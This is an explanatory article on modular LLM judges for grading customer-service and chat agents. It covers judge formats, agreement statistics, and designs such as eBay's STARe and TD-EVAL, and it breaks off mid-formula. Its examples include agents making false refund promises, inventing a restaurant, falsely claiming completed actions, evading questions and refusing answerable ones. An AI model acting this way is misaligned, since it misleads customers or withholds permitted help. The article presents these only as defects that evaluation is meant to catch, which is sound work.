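# Modular LLM Judges for Evaluating Conversational Agents

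## How a language model grades a conversation

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output of another system. Developers of chatbots and customer-service agents use judges to grade far more conversations than their staff could. The grades help them decide which version of an agent to release and which conversations a person should review. Many developers now split the judge into modules that each check one thing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well a single judge grades conversations and how developers measure that.

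The judge is often a general-purpose model with a prompt. The prompt contains the conversation, one or more criteria, and an instruction on the form the judge's answer should take. Each criterion describes a single property, such as "the agent invented no facts". A rubric is a written set of criteria that also explains what each possible verdict means. Some prompts also include material to check the agent's replies against, such as a reference answer, the returns policy, or the customer's order record. The judge returns a number, a label such as pass or fail, or a preference between two replies, often with a short explanation.

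### One exchange, three formats

In an invented exchange, a customer tells an online shop's support agent that the kettle she bought forty days ago has stopped heating, and asks for a refund. The agent apologises, asks for the order number and, after she gives it, promises a full refund within five working days (reply A). The promise is friendly and quick, but false, because the shop gives refunds for only thirty days. After that, a faulty kettle qualifies for a free replacement under a one-year warranty. At the same point in the conversation, another version of the agent says that the refund period is over and that the shop will send a new kettle free of charge, and asks her to confirm her address (reply B).

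Pointwise judging grades one reply by itself, say for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Reply A could easily get a 5. Pairwise judging puts both replies in the prompt and asks for the better one, or a tie. Reference-guided judging adds the correct answer or, in this case, the returns policy to the prompt, so the judge can catch the false promise by comparing the reply with the policy. Without the policy, even a very capable judge has no good grounds for failing reply A, because some shops do give refunds after forty days.

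In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described these three formats and noted that developers can combine them by adding a reference to a pointwise or pairwise prompt. They also described the drawbacks of each. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten versions of an agent make 45 pairs. Pointwise scores avoid that problem, but they may miss small differences and tend to shift when the developer changes the judge model. A shop that grades live traffic has little choice but to use pointwise scores, since each customer gets only one reply.

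A small test in the same study shows how much a reference can help. GPT-4 graded answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When it was prompted to solve the problem first, the failures fell to 6. When it wrote its own solution separately and then received that solution as a reference, they fell to 3. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, gives its judge a question, a reference answer and the agent's answer, and the judge returns yes or no. The judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 items. Questions like these have one right answer, but the kettle complaint has many acceptable replies, so it is probably better to give the judge the policy than a model reply.

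### Why not count words, or ask people?

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) states that such metrics work well for translation when several references are available but fail in general chatbot settings. Suppose a customer complains about a kettle, and the reference reply is "We cannot refund this order, but we will send a replacement". A reply that changes "cannot" to "can" shares nearly every word with the reference but misstates the refund policy. "A new kettle is on its way" is an acceptable reply, but it shares almost no words with the reference.

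Developers check LLM judges against human review, which is slow and expensive, and human reviewers often disagree. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn independently, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The LLM judge did better where the people agreed more. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement in ratings of code summaries, commit messages and code readability. On every criterion, more than a third of the items lacked a strong consensus. Most studies still combine the ratings into one reference label and score the judge against it. On a disputed item, a judge can then be marked wrong for a verdict that several of the raters would have defended.

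### Accuracy, error rates and kappa

Suppose the shop's staff read 1,000 conversations and find a false promise in 50 of them. A judge checks the same conversations for false promises.

| | Staff found a false promise | Staff found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge passed it | 40 | 940 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of conversations on which the judge's verdict matches the human reference label, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The true-positive rate is the share of defective conversations that the judge flags, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound conversations that it flags, here 10 out of 950, or about 1%. This judge misses 80% of the false promises, and its accuracy is no higher than that of a program that passes every conversation.

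Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall proportions of flags and passes:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The staff flag 5% of conversations and the judge flags 2%. By chance, both would flag 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of the conversations and both would pass 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so $p_e$ = 0.932. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, which is also the score of the program that passes everything.

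Real dialogue data show the same pattern. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support agents, the judge and the human raters gave one system's dialogues the same score in 86.7% of cases, yet weighted kappa was only 0.19. *ES-MemEval* attributes the low kappa to the human raters scoring nearly everything highly, which left little variation for the judge to match.

Kappa also depends on how common the defect is. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained a violation. The first judge missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second missed 36 and raised 69. The second scores higher on accuracy, 90% to 85%, and on kappa, roughly 0.42 to 0.38 when calculated from the paper's counts. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge. They recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average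 of the share of defective responses that the judge flags and the share of sound responses that it passes. This measure does not depend on how common the defect is, and it ranks judges in the same order as the net detection rate (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate). A shop that worries more about missed false promises than about wasted review time would probably also prefer the first judge. Both error rates belong next to any accuracy figure.

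### The MT-Bench result and what came after it

The best-known evidence that LLM judges can substitute for human judges comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They collected answers from six models to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of comparisons, while two humans agreed in 81%.

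Both figures leave out ties, and the study counted a comparison as a tie if GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans, compared with 33% for a random judge. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched and nearly always when they were very unequal.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reran MT-Bench with 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. Accuracy without ties ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that cannot explain all of it, because with a chance rate of one third, 85% accuracy would still give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties probably account for much of the rest, since accuracy excludes comparisons that humans called a tie and kappa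 apparently includes them. The 2023 numbers are consistent with this explanation. With a chance rate of 33%, 66% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.49, which is within the range of the 2026 judges.

LLM judges' agreement with human raters on MT-Bench has hardly improved in three years. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, had a kappa of 0.451, and its GPT-5.4, from 2026, had 0.457. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, the same two models went from 0.31 to 0.61, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. In the original *JudgeBench* paper (2024), a judge built on GPT-4o picked the correct answer only 56.57% of the time, little better than chance. Judges have become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones but barely better at predicting which of two answers a given person will like, probably because people differ, as the 63% agreement among MT-Bench's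 own human raters suggests. He et al. likewise found that three recent frontier models did not consistently outperform older judges on their subjective ratings.

Results are better for yes/no criteria. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which covers software specifications, a single judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria (kappa 0.74), and the two reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% (kappa 0.75). In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge decided whether a model's response to a user committed a particular violation. The judge agreed with the humans 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The samples are small, with two reviewers in the first study and 90 items in the second, but a question like "did the agent promise a refund that the policy rules out?" looks much more like these yes/no questions than like a choice between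 two pleasant replies.

### Grading conversations and ranking systems

A judge that is unreliable on single conversations can still rank agents correctly. If its mistakes are random, they mostly cancel out over a few hundred conversations, and the better agent gets the higher average score.

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) has coding agents fix software problems by talking to a simulated user. The judge, Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, rates each dialogue from 1 to 3 on naturalness (how easy the agent is to understand and talk to) and on coherence (how logically its turns lead towards a solution). As a check, human annotators rated 360 dialogues on the same scales, 30 for each of 12 combinations of model and agent design. Agreement between the judge and the annotators was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence, measured by a weighted kappa that counts a two-point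 disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. King and Flanigan attribute the lower figure partly to the difficulty of following the logic of an entire dialogue.

The same coherence judge ordered 43 of 51 system pairs (84.3%) as the humans did, and the naturalness judge matched the humans on all 42 of its pairs. These counts exclude pairs whose human ratings did not differ significantly, out of 66 possible pairs for each quality. The results therefore don't show how well the judges order close pairs, which a developer will often have when comparing this week's agent with last week's. The coherence judge also scored some combinations as high as, or higher than, the one humans rated most coherent.

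Averaging reduces random error, but it does not remove a bias that favours one system throughout. A judge may favour the reply it reads first, longer replies or replies from its own model family. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. The median kappa with the human votes was 0.22. Some of the disagreement is presumably noise in the votes, since each comparison had only one user's vote. Noise is less able to explain the errors in how the judges ranked the nine systems. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 between the judges' rankings and the human ranking. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, the two best judges each put 2 in the wrong order and the worst put 15. Before collecting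 the verdicts, Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found more consistent rankings when three judges graded the same responses from 14 models against rubrics. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but changing the judge moved a model's absolute score by 5 to 9 points. A developer choosing between two agents could accept that difference if the same judge graded both. The kettle shop has one agent in service and requires, say, 95% of conversations to pass, so it could meet or miss its target just by changing the judge.

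## What a judge module is and how pipelines are divided

A module is a component of a judge pipeline with its own question, inputs and verdict. For the kettle complaint, one module could check the agent's reply against the returns policy for promises the policy rules out. Another could check whether the reply was courteous, without using the policy. Reply A would fail on the promise and pass on courtesy, and the shop would learn much more from those two verdicts than from a score of 3 out of 5.

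The shop could also get both verdicts from a single prompt that contains both questions. People who recommend modular judges often don't distinguish whether asking two separate questions helps from whether making two separate calls helps.

### Separate questions and separate calls

A judge can apply a rubric in three ways. In single-score judging, one call returns one overall score or preference. In whole-rubric judging, one call returns a separate verdict for every criterion. In per-criterion judging, each criterion gets its own call.

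| Arrangement | Calls for six criteria | Verdicts | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score | 1 | 1 | holistic, monolithic |
| Whole-rubric | 1 | 6 | holistic, batched |
| Per-criterion | 6 | 6 | independent, isolated, atomic |

The word "holistic" appears twice in the table because researchers use it for both arrangements. In *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) use it for a single score that covers several criteria. Six months later, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), they use it for a call that returns one verdict per criterion. Readers therefore need to know which arrangement researchers tested before they can interpret a finding that "holistic" judges do worse than split ones. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses clearer names, "batched" for whole-rubric judging and "independent" for per-criterion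 judging.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch list three advantages of scoring criteria separately. The judge is less likely to conflate criteria, developers can measure how reliable it is on each one, and the verdicts show what to fix in the agent. Whole-rubric judging also returns a verdict for each criterion, so it already provides the last two advantages, and only the first could require separate calls.

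Microsoft's training material for developers, *Implement LLM-as-judge evaluation for multi-agent systems*, warns that a single prompt covering factual accuracy, task completion, tone and consistency gives unreliable results. It recommends four specialised judges, which also get different evidence, such as a product catalogue for factual accuracy and the final state of the system for task completion. A developer who followed this advice would change the questions, the number of model calls and the evidence at once, and could not tell which change had helped.

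It is also possible to split the question and keep a single call. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compares four prompts for deciding whether a reference text supports an answer. With one prompt, the judge breaks the answer into claims and checks each against the reference. With another, it breaks the reference into claims and checks whether the answer covers them. A third prompt combines the two, and the fourth gives the judge a rubric and tells it not to break anything up. All four return one overall label from one call, so all four are single-score judges, even though three of them work through a list of narrow questions on the way. (Zhang calls only the fourth "holistic".)

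Some developers instruct the judge to keep criteria separate. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues at Dialpad, 2026) uses a whole-rubric prompt that tells the judge to score each dimension independently and not to let a high score on one inflate another. The benchmark *Useless but Safe?* (2026) instead puts each checklist item in a separate prompt, with the stated aim of avoiding the biases that come from scoring many items together. An instruction requires almost no extra computation, but the judge may not follow it. Separate prompts keep the other criteria out of the judge's input, but its general impression of the reply can still affect every verdict.

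### Dividing by criterion, stage, claim or request

The most familiar way to divide a pipeline is by criterion, as with Microsoft's four judges. The weakness of this approach is that some criteria apply only to certain conversations. For example, a module that checks whether the agent explained the warranty isn't useful when the customer wanted the shop's opening hours.

Developers deal with this by dividing the pipeline into stages. A gate is a module whose verdict decides whether later modules run. A router decides which modules run next, or which criteria they apply. The kettle shop could gate on whether the customer's request was clear and then route refund requests to a module that has the returns policy. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pipelines with a fixed sequence of steps from pipelines that choose their next step based on intermediate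 results. In both kinds, an early mistake affects everything after it. If a gate wrongly stops a conversation, the later modules can't correct the error because they never run. If a router picks the wrong criteria, even a perfect module will judge the conversation by them.

A pipeline can also divide the material it grades. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of false claims in multi-turn conversations, splits answers about law, research and medicine into individual claims. Its judge checks whether the reference cited for each claim is correct and supports the claim. Coding answers rarely contain citations, so the judge grades each one whole. A judge could check at least two claims in Reply A this way: that the customer will get a full refund, and that it will arrive within five working days.

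In a long conversation, the customer's requests are often a more natural unit to judge than the agent's claims. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, runs its success judge once for each request, after a rule-based gate. The judge receives only the messages, tool calls and final answer for that request, and is instructed to ignore whether the agent met the customer's other goals. Suppose the kettle customer had also asked to change her delivery address, and the agent had done that correctly. A judge of the whole conversation might call the result a partial success, while judging by request gives one pass and one failure. Meta's pipeline for business agents, described in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026), has a module that lists the customer's requests and then judges each one. Other pipelines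 divide the dialogue into turns or longer stretches.

### Dividing by type of evidence

Some questions can be answered without a language model. For example, a few lines of code can check whether an answer is in the required table format, and they will give the same verdict every time. In *BADGER* (2026), a framework for evaluating business systems, developers write rule-based checks in code and leave open-ended questions that depend on context to LLM judges.

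Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this division with a refund request from a frustrated customer. Code checks the final state of the system to confirm that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. The language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had looked up.

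The kettle complaint shows why the two kinds of evidence should be used together. After reply A, a check of the shop's system would find no refund, which would be the right outcome if the agent had explained the thirty-day limit. But the agent promised the refund anyway, and the check would not detect that. A judge that reads only the transcript would see a promise to send a new kettle but could not determine whether the agent had placed the order.

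Rule-based checks have their own mistakes. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the developer did not foresee. Dialpad's checker is less strict, and its findings go to the LLM judge as evidence. Laskar and colleagues tested 17 language models as support agents in 500 simulated scenarios based on workflows from real calls. For each conversation, the code checks three things:

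- whether the agent used every tool that the scenario requires;
- whether it called a tool outside the set it had and failed to recover;
- whether the conversation reached an end.

If a conversation fails any of the rule-based checks, the judge's prompt includes the failure. In a single call, the judge then classifies the outcome, grades five qualities from 1 to 5, and flags any action the agent claimed to have completed without a successful tool call. Code turns these verdicts into a pass or a fail. To pass, a conversation must end in success, a justified transfer to a person, or a justified statement that the request is out of scope. It must also score at least 4 for both following the workflow and respecting guardrails, with no flagged actions and no failed rule-based checks.

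By the definitions above, this is a whole-rubric judge, so Dialpad divides its pipeline by evidence but not by criterion. Telling the judge about a rule-based failure can change the grades and explanation that a developer reads afterwards, but not the overall result, because the failure already rules out a pass. If the checker was wrong, the judge may well repeat its mistake.

One agent model, Ministral-8B, passed the rule-based checks in 86.8% of conversations but passed overall in only 10.8%, averaged over five judge models. Qwen3.5-9B passed the rule-based checks less often, at 79.8%, but passed overall twice as often, at 21.6%. An agent can evidently call all the right tools and still handle the customer badly. The overall pass rates are less certain, because Laskar and colleagues had no human reference labels for these conversations. For the best agent, the overall pass rate ranged from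 33.8% to 58.6% depending on the judge.

### Modules, repeated calls and debating panels

A pipeline that makes many calls is not necessarily modular. *Autorubric* makes $N \times M$ calls for each submission, where $N$ is the number of judges and $M$ the number of criteria. With three judge models and six criteria, it makes 18 calls, but these divide the work into only six parts because all three models judge every criterion.

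Asking the same judge several times and averaging its scores (ensembling) reduces random variation. Asking different models, an arrangement often called a jury, can also dilute a bias that only one of them has. Neither technique narrows the question, so a question that is too vague for one judge will still be too vague for three. Microsoft's material treats juries as a separate technique from specialised judges. It suggests averaging the scores of three models that answer the same question and sending the conversation to a person when their scores differ by more than 3 points out of 10.

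In a debating panel, the judges also read one another's arguments. You et al. cite ChatEval, a system modelled on a courtroom, in which several agents discuss the same question as equals. They class such panels as "collective consensus" and pipelines that give each agent its own subtask as "task decomposition". Debate may expose an error that one judge would have missed, but it can also lead judges to conform to the majority. Later systems assigned fixed stances to some agents to prevent this. Per-criterion modules cannot influence one another this way unless the developer passes verdicts between them, as Dialpad does with its rule-based findings.

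### STARe, eBay's judge for a shopping agent

STARe combines several of these divisions, and its designers have published its decision rule in full. Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues (2026, *Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)*) built it for eBay's conversational search, where customers ask a shopping agent for products, advice or help with orders. It replaced Resolution, a judge that gave each reply a single score from 1 to 5 for how fully it satisfied the customer's query. Resolution gave developers little idea of what had gone wrong, sometimes favoured long or polished replies, and marked down friendly small talk for not completing a task.

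STARe grades one reply at a time, using the customer's latest message and the conversation so far. It works through three layers.

The first layer has four yes/no checks for critical misses: whether the agent lost track of the context, misunderstood the customer, broke a policy or safety requirement, or made something up. If the reply fails any check, it is rated Bad and the later layers do not run.

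The second layer begins with a router, which assigns the customer's message to one of about 20 intents, such as a gift search, a compatibility question, a return or small talk. For each intent, eBay's product team had listed what a good reply must include and what it must avoid. For a question about an existing order, the reply should show empathy and offer support, but should not blame the customer, invent internal details or guarantee an outcome. A content judge then marks which requirements the reply meets and which violations it contains, and rates it Bad, Acceptable or Excellent. Singh and colleagues give no formula for converting the marks into a rating.

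Only replies that the content judge rates Excellent reach the third layer. That layer's four checks cover whether the reply dealt with only part of the request, kept to eBay's tone, was clearly organised, and suggested relevant next steps. Any failure lowers the label to Acceptable, but never to Bad.

To write the rule compactly, let $g_c$ be 1 if the reply passes all the critical checks and 0 otherwise, let $g_p$ be the same for the third layer, and let $M_s$ be the content judge's rating. The final label $y$ is then

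$$
y = \begin{cases}
\text{Bad} & \text{if } g_c = 0 \text{ or } M_s = \text{Bad} \\
\text{Excellent} & \text{if } g_c = 1,\ M_s = \text{Excellent and } g_p = 1 \\
\text{Acceptable} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Under this rule, politeness cannot make up for a false statement, as it could in a weighted average. Reply A would be Bad however warmly the agent phrased it, as long as the module that checks for invented facts had the shop's returns policy.

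Singh and colleagues illustrate the design with a customer who writes "hey there!" The agent greets the customer, offers to help find great items on eBay, and asks what kind of Jordans or other products the customer is interested in. The reply passes the critical checks, so $g_c = 1$. (The mention of Jordans presumably refers to something earlier in the conversation; otherwise the reply might have failed the context check.) The router labels the message small talk. For that intent, the content judge only checks that the answer is brief, so it returns Excellent. The reply is clear and friendly and gives the customer an obvious next step, so $g_p = 1$ and the final label is Excellent. Under Resolution, replies like this often scored low because they completed no task.

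The improvement in this example comes from the router and the criteria it selects. A single prompt that told the judge to identify the intent first and then apply the matching requirements might do just as well, but Singh and colleagues do not report trying one. They also do not specify whether each critical check gets its own call. The example also depends on the router identifying the intent correctly. If it had labelled the greeting as broad product discovery, the requirements would have included curated suggestions with reasons and search queries. The reply contains none of these, so the content judge would probably have rated it Bad.

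### How well STARe's modules agree with people

Singh and colleagues tested the modules on 500 instances, with extra examples of rare errors such as hallucinations and policy violations. Four experts labelled the instances. Singh and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which extends the kappa described earlier to more than two raters by averaging observed agreement over every pair.

The paper's text reports strong alignment between the judge and the human raters, with kappas of 0.93 for understanding context, 0.83 for understanding the customer's message and 0.93 for the router. However, its results table lists these figures as agreement among the four humans alone. The table's other column adds the judge as a fifth rater, so neither column gives the agreement between the judge and the humans.

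That figure can be estimated. Four humans form 6 pairs. Adding the judge makes 10 pairs, of which only 4 include the judge. For structure and clarity, kappa was 0.96 among the humans and 0.80 among all five raters. If $k$ is the average kappa between the judge and a human, then

$$0.80 \approx \frac{6 \times 0.96 + 4k}{10}, \quad \text{so} \quad k \approx 0.56.$$

This estimate is approximate because it assumes that adding the judge doesn't change the rate of chance agreement. It is also sensitive to small errors: a difference of 0.01 in the five-rater kappa changes it by 0.025. The last column below shows the estimate for every module.

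| Module | Four humans | Four humans and judge | Judge with a human (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context understanding | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Understanding the message | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Policy and safety | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Hallucination | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Intent router | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Content | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Request partly missed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| eBay's tone | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
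| Structure and clarity | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Next steps | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

On eight of the ten modules, the judge agrees with the humans less than the humans agree with one another. Several of the estimates are still respectable, and the judge appears to do better than the humans at understanding the customer's message. The content judge also does about as well as can be expected, given how much the experts disagree about content. The weakest result is for structure and clarity, but it matters less because that module can only move a reply between Excellent and Acceptable. The estimates for the router and the policy check are more worrying, because a wrong intent can change the whole rating and a false policy alarm causes a good reply to be rated Bad.

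The table has no row for the final label, so it doesn't show how often STARe as a whole agrees with people. The extra examples of rare errors make the modules easier to test, but the kappas may be different on ordinary traffic, where such errors are less common.

Singh and colleagues also write that STARe improved inter-rater agreement by more than 30% over the old single-score judge "on similar instances". They describe no experiment behind the figure and do not make clear whether 30% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points, or which raters agreed more. They also call the design efficient but give no cost figures. Its use in diagnosis is better supported. In a limited sample of user feedback, errors that STARe detected were 1.63 times as common in conversations with negative feedback as in those with positive feedback. Singh and colleagues attribute about 15% of bad responses and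 half of policy violations to routing failures, presumably in the shopping agent and not in the judge, which a score from 1 to 5 could not have revealed.

### The argument for splitting

The case for splitting a judge, as these designs and recommendations present it, has four premises:

1. Judges answer narrower questions more accurately.
2. Criteria judged together distort one another.
3. Developers can combine the verdicts without losing the gain in accuracy.
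4. Cheaper judges can answer the narrower questions.

The claim about narrower questions is the most intuitive. You and colleagues attribute coarse scores to "cognitive overload" in judges that assess every dimension at once, and Microsoft bases its recommendation on the same idea but offers no comparison to support it. Practical experience is mixed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests grading each dimension with an isolated judge. An earlier post from Anthropic, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, reports that engineers tried several judges for the components of a research report, but found that one call with one prompt was the most consistent and the closest to human judgement. RAND compared automated grading methods and found that splitting by criterion consistently did worse than simpler approaches.

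Only the claim about distortion is an argument for separate calls, because a single prompt containing the whole rubric can ask the same narrow questions if the criteria don't interfere with one another. There is good evidence that verdicts shift when criteria are judged together. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-32B judged criteria both one at a time and together. The average gap between the two sets of verdicts grew from 0.203 with two criteria in the prompt to 0.362 with eight. The gap shows that verdicts depend on what else is in the prompt, but human reference labels are needed to determine which set is right.

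Even when each module is accurate, the aggregation rule can still produce an inaccurate final label. In STARe, any one of the four critical checks can make a reply Bad. If each check wrongly flagged 3% of sound replies, and the mistakes were independent, about 11% of sound replies would get the worst label. This matters less to a developer who wants the separate verdicts only for diagnosis than to one who uses the final label to decide which agent to release.

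Whether splitting saves money depends on which questions the developer has split off. A rule-based check of whether the agent asked for an order number costs almost nothing. Whether a promise fits the returns policy is also a narrow question, but the judge has to read the policy and the conversation together, which a small model may do poorly. Per-criterion judging also sends the conversation to a model again for each criterion. If the narrow questions still need the expensive model, splitting will cost more than the single call it replaces, unless gates stop enough of the extra calls.

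## Judging a turn, a stretch of dialogue or the whole conversation

Besides giving each module a question, a developer has to decide how much of the conversation one verdict covers. This unit of analysis may be a single turn, a longer stretch such as everything said about one request, or the whole conversation. It can be smaller than the context, which is the text the judge reads before judging. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, the judge grades one reply but also reads the conversation that led up to it. STARe's context check works the same way.

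### When every turn passes and the conversation fails

Suppose the kettle customer gives her order number in her first message. The agent apologises, explains that the warranty covers a replacement, and then asks for her order number. A judge that reads one turn at a time would pass the question because it is polite and relevant. It would pass the other turns too, and so miss that the customer has to repeat herself.

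Giving the judge the earlier turns solves this case, but some failures only become visible later. Suppose the customer also wants to change her delivery address, and the agent promises to do that once the warranty claim is finished. The promise is a good reply at the time, but if the conversation ends without the change, the agent has failed, and a judge that reads only up to the promise can't detect that. An agent can also ask ten sensible questions when three would have been enough, and then no single turn is at fault.

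Before LLM judges became common, researchers had found evidence that turn-level scores don't fully capture the quality of a whole dialogue. *DynaEval* (2021) cites a 2020 study by Mehri and Eskenazi in which chatbots outscored humans on turn-level criteria such as interestingness and specificity, but fell far below them on coherence and likability over a whole dialogue. In *FineD-Eval* (2022), every automatic metric designed for whole dialogues did better on multi-turn conversations than the metrics designed for turns. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) trained a model to predict whether people would rate a dialogue as good. The model's F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 as perfect) was 0.73 with combined turn-level signals alone and 0.81 when signals from the whole dialogue were added.

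### How much a module should read

Giving every module the whole transcript has several drawbacks. *MELISSA*, a framework presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on multi-turn interactions, starts from the observation that LLM judges struggle with long conversations. A single verdict on a long conversation also doesn't show that the first half was good and the second half bad. If the shop eventually honours the refund promised in reply A as a gesture of goodwill, a judge that has read the ending may overlook that the promise broke the policy. Every module that rereads the conversation also adds to the cost.

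A judge that reads only a stretch of dialogue can miss relevant information elsewhere in the conversation. The judge in *ToolTurns* receives only the messages about one request, so it would not detect that the customer had already given her order number while discussing another request. The right amount of context depends on the question. A module needs little more than the customer's last message to check whether a reply is courteous, but it needs all the messages after a promise to check whether the agent kept it.

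### Scoring turns and comparing dialogues

*TD-EVAL* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) judges both single turns and whole dialogues. It evaluates agents that complete tasks such as booking a table. The judge (GPT-4o by default) first grades each reply from 1 to 5 on three criteria: whether it fits the conversation, agrees with the database results, and follows the policy. Each criterion has its own prompt, which includes the dialogue so far and the database results. The judge then reads two agents' complete dialogues and picks the better one or calls them equal. These preferences determine the agents' Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses.

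One of their examples is the reverse of the order-number case. A customer wants an expensive Caribbean restaurant in the centre of town. The database returns no matches, but the agent claims to have found one and offers to book it. The customer then asks for European food instead, and the agent correctly reports three restaurants. The dialogue scores 100% on the benchmark's own metrics, which check its outcome. The turn-level judge scores the false reply 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33.

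In another example, an agent tells a customer that a shop has 12 T-shirt options, and the benchmark accepts the answer. The turn-level judge flags the mistake on all three criteria. However, two of its explanations give the number of listed options as 10 and the third gives 11, which shows that separate calls can misread the same evidence in different ways.

These examples show that turn-level judging can catch errors that simple outcome checks miss, but an LLM judge reading the whole dialogue might also have caught the invented restaurant.

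To test the scores, nine people rated 90 dialogues containing 490 turns. The judge's agreement with them was 0.50 on Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one in five for a five-point scale, so the judge and the human gave exactly the same score about 60% of the time. On a smaller set of five dialogues that ten people rated, the humans' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.54. But nearly 90% of the human scores on the smaller set were 4 or 5. If the larger set was similar, it contained few of the bad turns that turn-level grading is supposed to find.

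The two steps also rank agents differently. Among the seven agents evaluated in both, Llama-3.1-405B came second on turn scores but fifth in the dialogue comparisons, while GPT-4o rose from fourth to second. The paper's text gives a different set of dialogue results, with Mistral-Large second and GPT-4o third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is first and GPT-3.5 last in both sets, so only the middle of the ranking is in doubt. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that some agents recover well from local mistakes, which a comparison of whole dialogues would reward. That is plausible, but they did not check the judge's choices between dialogues against human preferences, so it is unclear which ranking is better.

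### Finding one bad turn in a whole conversation

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, tested directly whether judges that read whole conversations can find a single bad turn. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document, which was a machine-learning paper, a text on biomedical research or a company's financial filing. In one conversation of each pair, it planted one flaw in one turn. There were seven types of flaw:

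- contradicting an earlier reply;
- forgetting an instruction that the user gave early on;
- evading the question while appearing thorough;
- burying the answer in a disorganised reply;
- making up an answer that the document does not contain;
- refusing a question that the document does answer;
- picking one meaning of an ambiguous question without asking which the user intended.

In the other conversation, the assistant faced a similar situation and handled it well. For example, if the flaw was a made-up answer, the user in the good conversation also asked something the document could not answer, and the assistant said so. Judges therefore could not identify the flawed conversation from the user's questions alone.

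GPT-5.5 was then given the intended answer for each pair and checked the pair against it, and 821 of 1,200 passed. Tang and colleagues removed 118 pairs that all the judges got right or all got wrong, since these can't separate good judges from bad ones. They also removed 17 that human reviewers had found faulty or ambiguous, and the hardest 5% of the rest, where they expected more labelling errors. That left 652 pairs.

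They ran 21 judges on these pairs in spring 2026. To get credit, a judge had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Each attempt counts as a match between a judge and a conversation pair, and both receive an Elo rating. The probability that the judge wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{pair}} - R_{\text{judge}})/400}}$$

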